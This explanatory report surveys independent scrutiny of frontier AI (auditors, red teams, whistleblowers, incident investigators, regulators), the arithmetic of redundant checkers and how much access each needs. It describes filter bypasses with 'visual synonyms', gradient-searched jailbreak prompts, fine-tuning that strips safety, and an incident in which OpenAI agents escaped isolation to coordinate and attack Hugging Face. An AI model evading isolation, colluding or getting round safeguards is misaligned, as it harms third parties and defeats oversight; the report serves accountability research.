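# Independent Scrutiny of AI Systems: Auditors, Red Teams, Whistleblowers, Incident Reporters and Regulators

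## Who scrutinises AI systems, and how do they differ?

Before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its developer (the company that trains the model and decides on its release) typically measures how well it writes code, whether it will help a user build a weapon, and how often it deceives people. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. Outsiders run evaluations too, and other outsiders check a company's practices, collect accounts of harm or enforce the law. This report uses "scrutineer" for any person or body that examines an AI system or its developer and is not part of the team that built it. Most of the argument about scrutineers concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a handful of companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI produce.

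### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

The people who build a model know it best. They chose its training data, can inspect its internals, and can test it before anyone else has seen it. But their company is racing to sell a more capable model, so it gains from a favourable result when it judges whether that model is too risky to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this conflict of interest puts pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Results can be skewed even when nobody lies, because members of a close team tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, a habit that psychologists call groupthink.

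The company also decides what the public hears. When it releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Readers can seldom tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or dropped an awkward finding. Brundage and colleagues found that the cards often omit details of method and sometimes do not name the outside testers. In a 2024 keynote, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence, said that as standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

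Publishing everything about an AI system would not be enough, because some details, such as how a model might help someone make a pathogen, should stay secret, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent experts to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with a company's books. As an example of what can happen without independent scrutiny, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where regulators had deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification. Several of the group work for organisations that assess AI, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Some direct evidence from AI does support it, since British and American government testers have found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed.

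### What an outsider can look at

A system card covers one model, while a safety framework is a developer's published, company-wide rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, such as holding back a dangerous model until stronger safeguards are ready. Anyone can compare the two documents to check whether the company followed its rules, but the check relies on the company's own account of what it did.

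To go further, a scrutineer needs access to the model, which people in the field divide into three degrees. With black-box access, a tester can only send questions and read the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the developer's technical documents or the raw chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers). White-box access opens the full internals, including the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and only a select few saw a model early. These terms don't cover access to the company itself, including its meeting records, its security practices and its staff, who may or may not be free to talk.

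### The actors

An **external auditor** is an outside body that uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, came close to this role when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit supports. They do not think full audits of frontier developers exist yet.

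A **red team** attacks or provokes a system to find its flaws before others do. Developers have their own red teams and also invite outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched in 2022. Red teamers got past its filters for sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", requests for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the filters before launch. Invited evaluators do related but more structured work, running set tests and scoring the results.

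**Uninvited researchers and journalists** do not need the developer's permission. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini has got models to reveal personal information from their training data and has shown how to steal parts of a commercial language model. Carlini began as a penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their software, a field with rules about whom to tell about flaws and when. Carlini told the workshop that Stanford HAI covered that the procedure for AI flaws amounts to writing a paper and posting it online. Journalists rely on sources and documents. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial freedom the month before.

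**Employees** are not fully independent scrutineers, since they work for the company that built the system. An employee becomes a whistleblower by reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but that many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

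An **incident reporter** records an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The reporter may be the victim, a bystander, a journalist or the company itself. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, collects these reports, which vary considerably in severity. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries and found cases involving self-driving cars and one about a machine-learning book with invented citations.

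An **incident investigator** tries to establish how and why an incident happened. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which was far too much text to read without help from AI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information.

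An **AI security institute** is a government body that tests advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested models before release by agreement with the developers, who can refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for British testing.

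A **regulator** has legal power over developers. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and an age check. That authority was applying general privacy law. Newer statutes deal with AI developers directly:

- California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.
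- New York's RAISE Act covers much the same large developers, where they build or offer their models in the state.
- The EU AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company has its seat, with extra duties for the most capable models.

The table gives the usual position of each actor. Individual contracts and laws depart from it.

| Actor | What they can see | When they act | Who pays or can punish them | What they may publish | What they can compel |
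|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor | Non-public documents, staff and models, as far as the contract allows | At intervals, or around a release | The developer chooses the auditor, often pays, and can end the work | A report, after the developer's redactions | Nothing beyond the contract |
| Invited red team or evaluator | Mostly outputs; sometimes early versions or chains of thought | Mostly before release | The developer grants access, sometimes pays, and need not invite them again | Whatever the agreement permits | Nothing |
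| Uninvited researcher or journalist | The released product, public records, leaks | Mostly after release | An employer or funder pays; the developer can close accounts or sue | Anything lawful | Nothing |
| Employee | Internal matters close to the employee's own job | At any time | The developer pays, and can dismiss or sue | Little in public without legal risk; more to the authorities | Nothing, though a report may set off an official inquiry |
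| Incident reporter | The harm and its immediate circumstances | After the event | Often nobody pays; an employer may retaliate | Their own account | Nothing |
| Incident investigator | The logs and transcripts that the developer hands over | After the event | The developer controls access | Findings, after redactions | Nothing, unless a law grants powers |
| AI security institute | Models before and after release, sometimes with internal information | Mostly before release | Taxpayers pay; the developer can withhold its next model | Selected results, within its agreements | Nothing where testing is voluntary |
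| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | When a report falls due or it suspects a breach | Taxpayers pay; courts and legislators can rein it in | Decisions and penalties, without trade secrets | Documents, changes and fines, within its statute |

Most people who see a model before release have been given access by the developer, subject to conditions. In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its staff saw the companies' most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and the companies had no right to approve the final publication, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing. METR's staff sometimes held back an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant,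 partly because their work depends on good relations with the companies. This dependence is not only financial. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. Uninvited researchers have no such relationship to protect, but they usually see no more than a customer does.

One organisation can fill more than one role, as METR's several appearances suggest. It may be an evaluator one month and an investigator another, with different access and a different agreement each time. How far a reader can rely on the result depends on the terms of the particular job.

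### Testing, auditing, reporting and enforcing

Newspapers and politicians often use "audit" for any outside look at an AI company, so the word covers at least four activities used to answer different questions.

Testing a model shows how one version behaves under particular conditions. A model may refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company leaves its weights open to theft or lets staff use a less guarded version internally. Finding such problems requires an audit of the organisation, which gathers evidence about its security, decision-making and internal use of AI, and checks that evidence against the company's claims and a standard. METR's review of the four developers was partly an audit of this kind. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start running on their own, without human knowledge or permission, and looked at the companies' monitoring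 as well as their models. But METR had no established template to follow, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, noted in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit entails. Without a standard, an auditor can describe a company's practices but cannot certify that the company has passed.

Incident reports describe events that have already happened, which may include failures that no test or audit anticipated, and they need not explain the cause. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Enforcement requires a binding rule and an authority with the power to act on a breach. An auditor can record that a company broke a promise, but any consequences depend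 on the company's customers and investors, or on a regulator if the promise was also a legal duty. Regulators depend on tests, audits and reports for much of what they know.

### From red teams to auditors, 2022 to 2026

Outside scrutiny of frontier models began largely by invitation. OpenAI has used external red teams since DALL-E 2 in 2022 and says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, released in 2023. That October a US executive order, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming and told the federal standards agency to write guidelines for it. Britain set up its AI safety institute the next month. By 2025 the British and American institutes and several private groups were examining early versions of OpenAI's o3 model, according to the company's response to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey. The same year *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*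 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and adverse-event reporting as separate tools, and California enacted SB 53 a few months later. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing federal officials to vet advanced systems for up to a month before release if the developer agreed, Newsday reported. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that would do so at OpenAI. On 3 December the White House announced a voluntary accord under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026)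 points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

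## Why use several scrutineers instead of one?

Asking several outside groups to examine one AI model costs more than asking one, and the groups will duplicate some of each other's work. In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, Martin Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, defended such duplication, which administrators tend to treat as waste. He opened with a flight he had taken on which the rudder went wrong and the pilot landed safely using other parts of the aircraft. Engineers call a part redundant if something else can do its work when it fails, and airliners have many such parts. Landau thought that government needed redundancy too.

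Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a blog about American military procurement, quotes Landau's claim that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability". A few cheap, fallible units may therefore do better than one expensive unit built to be perfect. Landau also argued that organisations discover their mistakes through duplication. The blog's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect an error. The US Defense Department, in the blog's own example, was paying more than $400 million for an average rocket launch, and learned that this was too much only when a rival supplier, SpaceX, could reach low Earth orbit for under $100 million. Similarly, when two evaluators test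 the same AI model and get different answers, they learn that at least one of them is wrong, a warning that a lone evaluator would not get.

### The arithmetic of several testers

Landau took his mathematics from John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to make a dependable computer from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. As *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes, the solution was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept whatever answer most of them gave. Engineers then found that redundancy let them calculate reliability levels far too high to demonstrate in a laboratory. If a part has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in some period, and an independent backup has the same chance, the probability that both fail is the product of the two chances, or 1 in 100 million.

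Several scrutineers can catch flaws that one would miss. Suppose, as an illustration, that three testers each miss 30% of the serious flaws in a model. If their misses are independent, meaning that one tester missing a flaw doesn't make the others more or less likely to miss it, then all three will miss the same flaw in only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases, compared with 30% for a single tester.

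Now suppose that a tenth of the flaws lie beyond the reach of all three, perhaps because they appear only in a version of the model that the company uses internally. Call this hidden share *h*. The testers miss every hidden flaw, and they miss the visible ones independently, so the share that escapes everyone is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × (the product of the testers' miss rates on visible flaws).

Each tester still catches 70% of all flaws. Of every 100 flaws, a tester misses the 10 hidden ones and 20 of the 90 visible ones, or 22.2% of the visible flaws. All three testers miss about 1.1% of the visible flaws (the cube of 22.2%), so the share of all flaws that escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.011, or 11.0%. That is about four times as many as before. Marc Brooker (2023) uses a formula of the same form for cloud computing, where machines can replace one another unless the data centre that houses them all fails.

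| Who examines the model | Share of flaws that everyone misses (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| One tester | 30% |
| Three testers with independent misses | 2.7% |
| Three testers, with a tenth of flaws hidden from all of them | 11.0% |
| The same, plus a fourth similar tester | 10.2% |
| The same three, plus an insider who reveals half of the hidden flaws | 6.0% |

No number of similar testers could bring the share of flaws missed below 10%. The insider in the last row contributes more than six times as much as a fourth tester would, despite finding only 5% of all flaws where each tester found 70%. That ranking depends on the size of *h*. If only 1% of flaws were hidden, three testers would miss 3.5%, a fourth would cut this to 1.7%, and the insider would cut it only to 3.0%. Testers cannot estimate *h* from their own results, because the hidden flaws do not appear in them.

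More scrutineers also raise more false alarms. If each of three wrongly reports a serious flaw in 5% of sound models, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm for 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of sound models. A developer could follow von Neumann and act only when at least two of the three agree, which would reduce false alarms to 0.7%. But the same rule would miss 21.6% of real flaws, even with independent testers and nothing hidden, and would always dismiss a warning from a lone insider. Investigating each alarm is safer than voting, but it takes staff time, and people who have investigated too many false alarms start ignoring new ones. In 1989, the pilot of a Boeing 737 in trouble near Kegworth, England, shut down the wrong engine. Vibration gauges indicated the mistake, but the pilot disregarded them because, as Downer notes, such gauges had a reputation for unreliability.

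### Why scrutineers miss the same things

Aviation has repeatedly relied too heavily on the product rule. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Each engine was a backup for the others, but all four had flown into the same cloud of volcanic ash. The guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket had an identical backup. On the maiden flight in 1996, the computer's software produced a number too large for it to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to the backup, which failed in the same way a few milliseconds later. Downer also describes an airliner on which several engines failed during one flight because the same mechanics had serviced every engine and left the same seals out of each.

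Scrutineers invited by the same AI developer can all miss the same problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. If a company gives three groups the same version of a model for the same two weeks, all three will miss a change made in the third week, however good they are.

Teams that work separately on the same task may still make the same mistakes. Jack Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of a small program for interpreting radar images of missiles. Several versions shared faults, many of which came from a weak grasp of geometry or of how computers round numbers. Downer takes such experiments to show that deliberately different designs are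 safer than identical copies, but less safe than the product rule predicts. People with similar training tend to find the same parts of a specification hard. AI evaluation is a small field, and two groups that use the same public benchmarks may well find the same things hard.

They may also use the same AI. METR's investigators needed AI to get through the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, and a reader of that kind brings its own blind spots to every investigation that uses it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli then worked out how many independent voters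 the panel was worth, using the formula

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more of the same could never raise this above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be fair readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree. But differences in difficulty explained under a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, and the panel was worth only two to two and a half votes on other kinds of task as well.

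People seem to differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The difference may grow as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes, although neither covers the models of late 2026.

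Choosing checkers from different developers is an obvious remedy, but it may not achieve much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, that happens at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

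The product rule is the part before the plus sign, and the rest is the penalty for shared mistakes. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Both models in these mixed pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% for pairs from one family, and with another method the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the matched ones. Some of the mixed pairs had lower correlation but also lower accuracy. The correlation between any two testers in the worked example is also 0.26, where each misses 30% of flaws and both miss 14.4%. Other patterns of error could produce the same correlation, but it is plausible that a tenth of flaws are hidden from every tester, at least where the checkers are AI models.

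### Who exposes corporate fraud

Different kinds of scrutineer have long examined the same companies for financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds that came to light in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They concluded that detection "takes a village", meaning that it depends on many different parties. Their 216 cases came from shareholder lawsuits against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. Most of the companies paid to settle without admitting anything, so the frauds remain allegations.

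Dyck and colleagues then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first exposed it. Often it was not the person the press had celebrated. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower. In 64 cases the company's own governance had exposed the problem, typically after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17% and short sellers, who make money when a company's shares fall, exposed 14.5%. The media exposed 13%, industry regulators such as those for health or energy 13%, and auditors about 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job includes protecting investors against fraud, exposed 7%. When they weighted the cases by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose to 24% and the auditors' fell to 7%.

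These percentages cover only frauds that eventually came out, so they omit those that nobody found and those that companies stopped early. They also don't measure skill, because every company had an auditor, while journalists looked closely at only some of them. The study credits each case to a single discoverer, so it cannot show how many frauds would have stayed secret if that discoverer had kept quiet, which we would need to know to estimate the value of redundancy. It does show that the two official watchdogs, auditors and the SEC, were together first to detect the fraud in fewer than a fifth of the cases that escaped internal control. Relying on them alone would at best have delayed the discovery of the rest.

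AI differs from accounting in ways that affect who is likely to find a problem. Someone in the company knows about a fraud, because someone committed it. But a model may have a dangerous ability that no employee has noticed or can report, so outside testing is more valuable for AI than these figures for auditors would suggest. A developer whose stock isn't traded also has no short sellers watching it. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to AI companies. Dyck and colleagues' explanation for them is more likely to apply: people expose wrongdoing when they have easy access to information and something to gain by speaking.

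### When scrutineers know about each other

People may take less care when they know that colleagues are checking the same thing, whereas an aircraft engine runs just as hard when there are others on the wings. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, described this problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* in 2004. American officials were adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and Sagan warned that more guards could make a site less secure.

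Social shirking, or diffusion of responsibility, is the most familiar danger. Sagan's explanation, reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is that engineers rarely consider it because their backup units are unaware of each other. An AI evaluator with two weeks to examine a model might skip the tests for help with cyberattacks, assuming a government institute will run them, while the institute assumes the evaluator will. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits will specialise, but ask that auditors together cover a company's AI systems, hardware and governance. That requires somebody to keep track of who is covering what.

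Redundancy can also encourage people to take greater risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber O-rings in the joint that failed in January 1986. On the night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the primary ring. Four senior managers at the contractor dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that there was a secondary ring, but the cold had stiffened both. Overconfidence in the backup is one of several explanations for the decision, and other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules of evidence. A developer could become overconfident in the same way and cut its own tests short because three outside groups are about to run theirs.

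Sagan's remaining worry is that an added unit can itself cause a common-mode failure, a single fault that disables everything at once. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is then 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different numbers, when it gave the 777 two engines. In AI scrutiny, the nearest equivalent to an exploding engine is a leak, since every additional group that holds a copy of a model's weights is another place they could be stolen from.

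Sagan showed only that adding guards can backfire. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that the result depends on how much shirking one assumes. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is then most effective with two guards and useless with six. When Bunn instead assumed that each newcomer multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness no longer collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, a larger force soon became almost perfectly effective. Bunn also noted that a larger force can improve individual performance, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. It can also have two people watch each other wherever one traitor could do great damage.

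There was no public data on which curve was right. Bunn suggested finding out through mock attacks designed by people independent of the guards. An AI developer could run a similar test by planting known flaws in a model, giving it to one, two or four groups, telling some of them that others are looking, and counting what each group finds. The result would also give a rough estimate of *h*, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

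### Which differences matter

Three evaluators add little more than one if they see the same material, use the same methods and depend on the same client. Differences in access do the most to reduce the hidden share of flaws, *h*. Dyck and colleagues estimate that having inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. The effect disappeared when they gave the biggest frauds more weight, which suggests that outsiders will investigate when enough is at stake. In AI, employees and incident reporters are well placed to reduce *h* because what they see does not depend on what the developer shows to testers.

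A scrutineer's access is of little use if speaking out would harm them. In the fraud study, half of the auditors who blew the whistle lost the client within the year or shortly after, compared with about 15% of auditors at fraudulent companies who stayed silent. Employees who spoke out have often suffered heavily too, but American law gives those who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where this reward is more often available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% elsewhere. Evaluators invited by an AI developer, such as METR, all depend on the developer's goodwill, so it helps to add a critic whom the developer can neither reward nor exclude, even one with less skill and poorer access.

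Using several methods helps most when they draw on different evidence, which engineers call functional diversity. US Navy navigators, for instance, find a ship's position both by satellite and by its bearings from landmarks, and trust the result when the two agree. Scrutineers of AI could likewise test a model's behaviour, read the company's internal records, and collect reports of what happened after release. These sources are never fully independent. For example, a company that has fooled itself about a risk may leave that risk out of both its records and what it asks testers to examine. Even so, these sources share fewer weaknesses than three runs of similar tests.

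A scrutineer's legal position determines what they can obtain and disclose. Industry regulators exposed some of the frauds in the study using powers unrelated to finance. An AI regulator could likewise obtain documents that a contract keeps from an auditor, and an employee may have legal protection for telling the authorities what an auditor has promised to keep confidential. One clause in a developer's standard agreement could stop every invited group from disclosing the same finding, but it would not bind an uninvited researcher.

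## How much access does a scrutineer need?

The access a scrutineer needs depends on the claim they want to check. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses to write malware. To learn whether the company's safety committee saw the test results before approving a launch, an outsider needs the meeting minutes and probably an interview with someone who attended. The table lists eight kinds of access, starting with what any customer has.

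| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The chatbot refuses plain requests for malware | The underlying model is unable to write malware |
| Programming interface (API), for sending requests in bulk | The model gets 90% of a set of medical questions right | The model never saw those questions in training |
| A version without safeguards | The model fails to break into a test network even when nothing makes it refuse | Nobody could teach it to do so with a little extra training |
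| Raw reasoning and activity logs | No AI agent in the company switched off its monitoring last month | No agent considered doing so without writing it down |
| Weights and training data | The company removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data | Only twelve employees can copy the weights |
| Internal documents | The safety committee received the test results before it approved the release | Nobody raised a worry that the minutes leave out |
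| Staff interviews | Safety staff felt able to delay a launch | The model has no dangerous ability that the staff have missed |
| The company's premises | The machines holding the weights have the locks and network restrictions that the company describes | No copy of the weights exists elsewhere |

Passing such a test seldom proves the claim. The logs may be incomplete, and a tester who fails to make a model break into a network may not have tried hard enough. More sensitive access also doesn't always include less sensitive access. A person who has the model's weights, for example, still doesn't know what is in the meeting minutes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A tester who could only question a model would find it very hard to detect a backdoor,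 a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, even with the full training data.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do more clearly than testing the public product. A commercial chatbot is a model with filters that screen its inputs and outputs. When the chatbot refuses a request, a customer cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability, had it but declined, or never received the request. Developers can switch off the filters and supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse. Testing that version shows roughly what someone could do with the model if they stole it or got round its safeguards.

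Access achieves little if the developer has made no claim definite enough to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four such claims about whether a model covertly works against its developer:

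- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
- Thorough tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never tried while working inside the company.
- The company would notice any reasoning about subversion.

An outsider with only the finished model could investigate the tendency, but would need training records and internal logs to check the rest.

### The case against black-box audits

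*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that auditors need more than a model's answers. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and they have to guess which ones matter. They can therefore find failures, but they cannot rule them out without further assumptions. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to behave well on those without fixing the underlying flaw.

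With white-box access, a tester can search much more efficiently for prompts that produce forbidden answers. The tester uses the weights to calculate a gradient, which indicates how small changes to the input would push the model towards such an answer, then makes the most promising change, recalculates, and repeats. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person guessing would almost never find them. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then found that the attacks worked on the closed models too.

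A tester can also alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Some failures are easier to trigger this way than through any prompt, so testers can be more confident in a model that stays safe under these changes. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not erased. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models.

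Examining a model's internal activity may even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Questioning the model could turn up examples of pandering, but finding none would prove little. If a classifier could not tell from the internal activity whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, the model would seem to lack the information it needs to pander. But the classifier might just be a poor one, and the paper acknowledges that such methods are still imperfect.

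Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors can use this information to decide where to look and to trace a problem to its source. For instance, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box testing. It treats such testing as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that the tests work on any kind of model, reflect how the system behaves in practice, and carry less risk than deeper access. For a question about what a product does to people, such as whether a hiring tool ranks women lower, the product's outputs may well be the best evidence. The argument for deeper access is stronger when the claim is about what a model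 could do, or would do in conditions no tester has thought of.

That argument still rests largely on work with open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box methods on a closed model. The two papers' support for deeper access is also less independent than it looks, because Stephen Casper is an author of both and of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

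### What outsiders were getting in 2025 and 2026

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels used to grade audits. AL1 combines black-box access with basic information. AL2 adds grey-box access, such as fine-tuning the model and seeing the probabilities behind each word of its answers, along with more detail about the company's own tests. AL3 adds access to the model's internals and the full internal reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, using existing safeguards.

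In 2025 outsiders got some of the access included in AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. But no frontier developer appeared to have shared more than an outline of its training data. These findings come from public documents, so private agreements may have provided more access.

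Outside scrutineers gained more access to AI companies during 2026. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cited the attack in arguing that evaluators should be present permanently. Evaluators had typically tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but this problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Draft EU rules described by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would include employee-level access among the European Commission's powers.

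OpenAI's agreements in November were narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, under rules limiting what they could see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

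### What developers stand to lose

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model, and the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Access through an API can also reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a closed model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to each word it might produce next.

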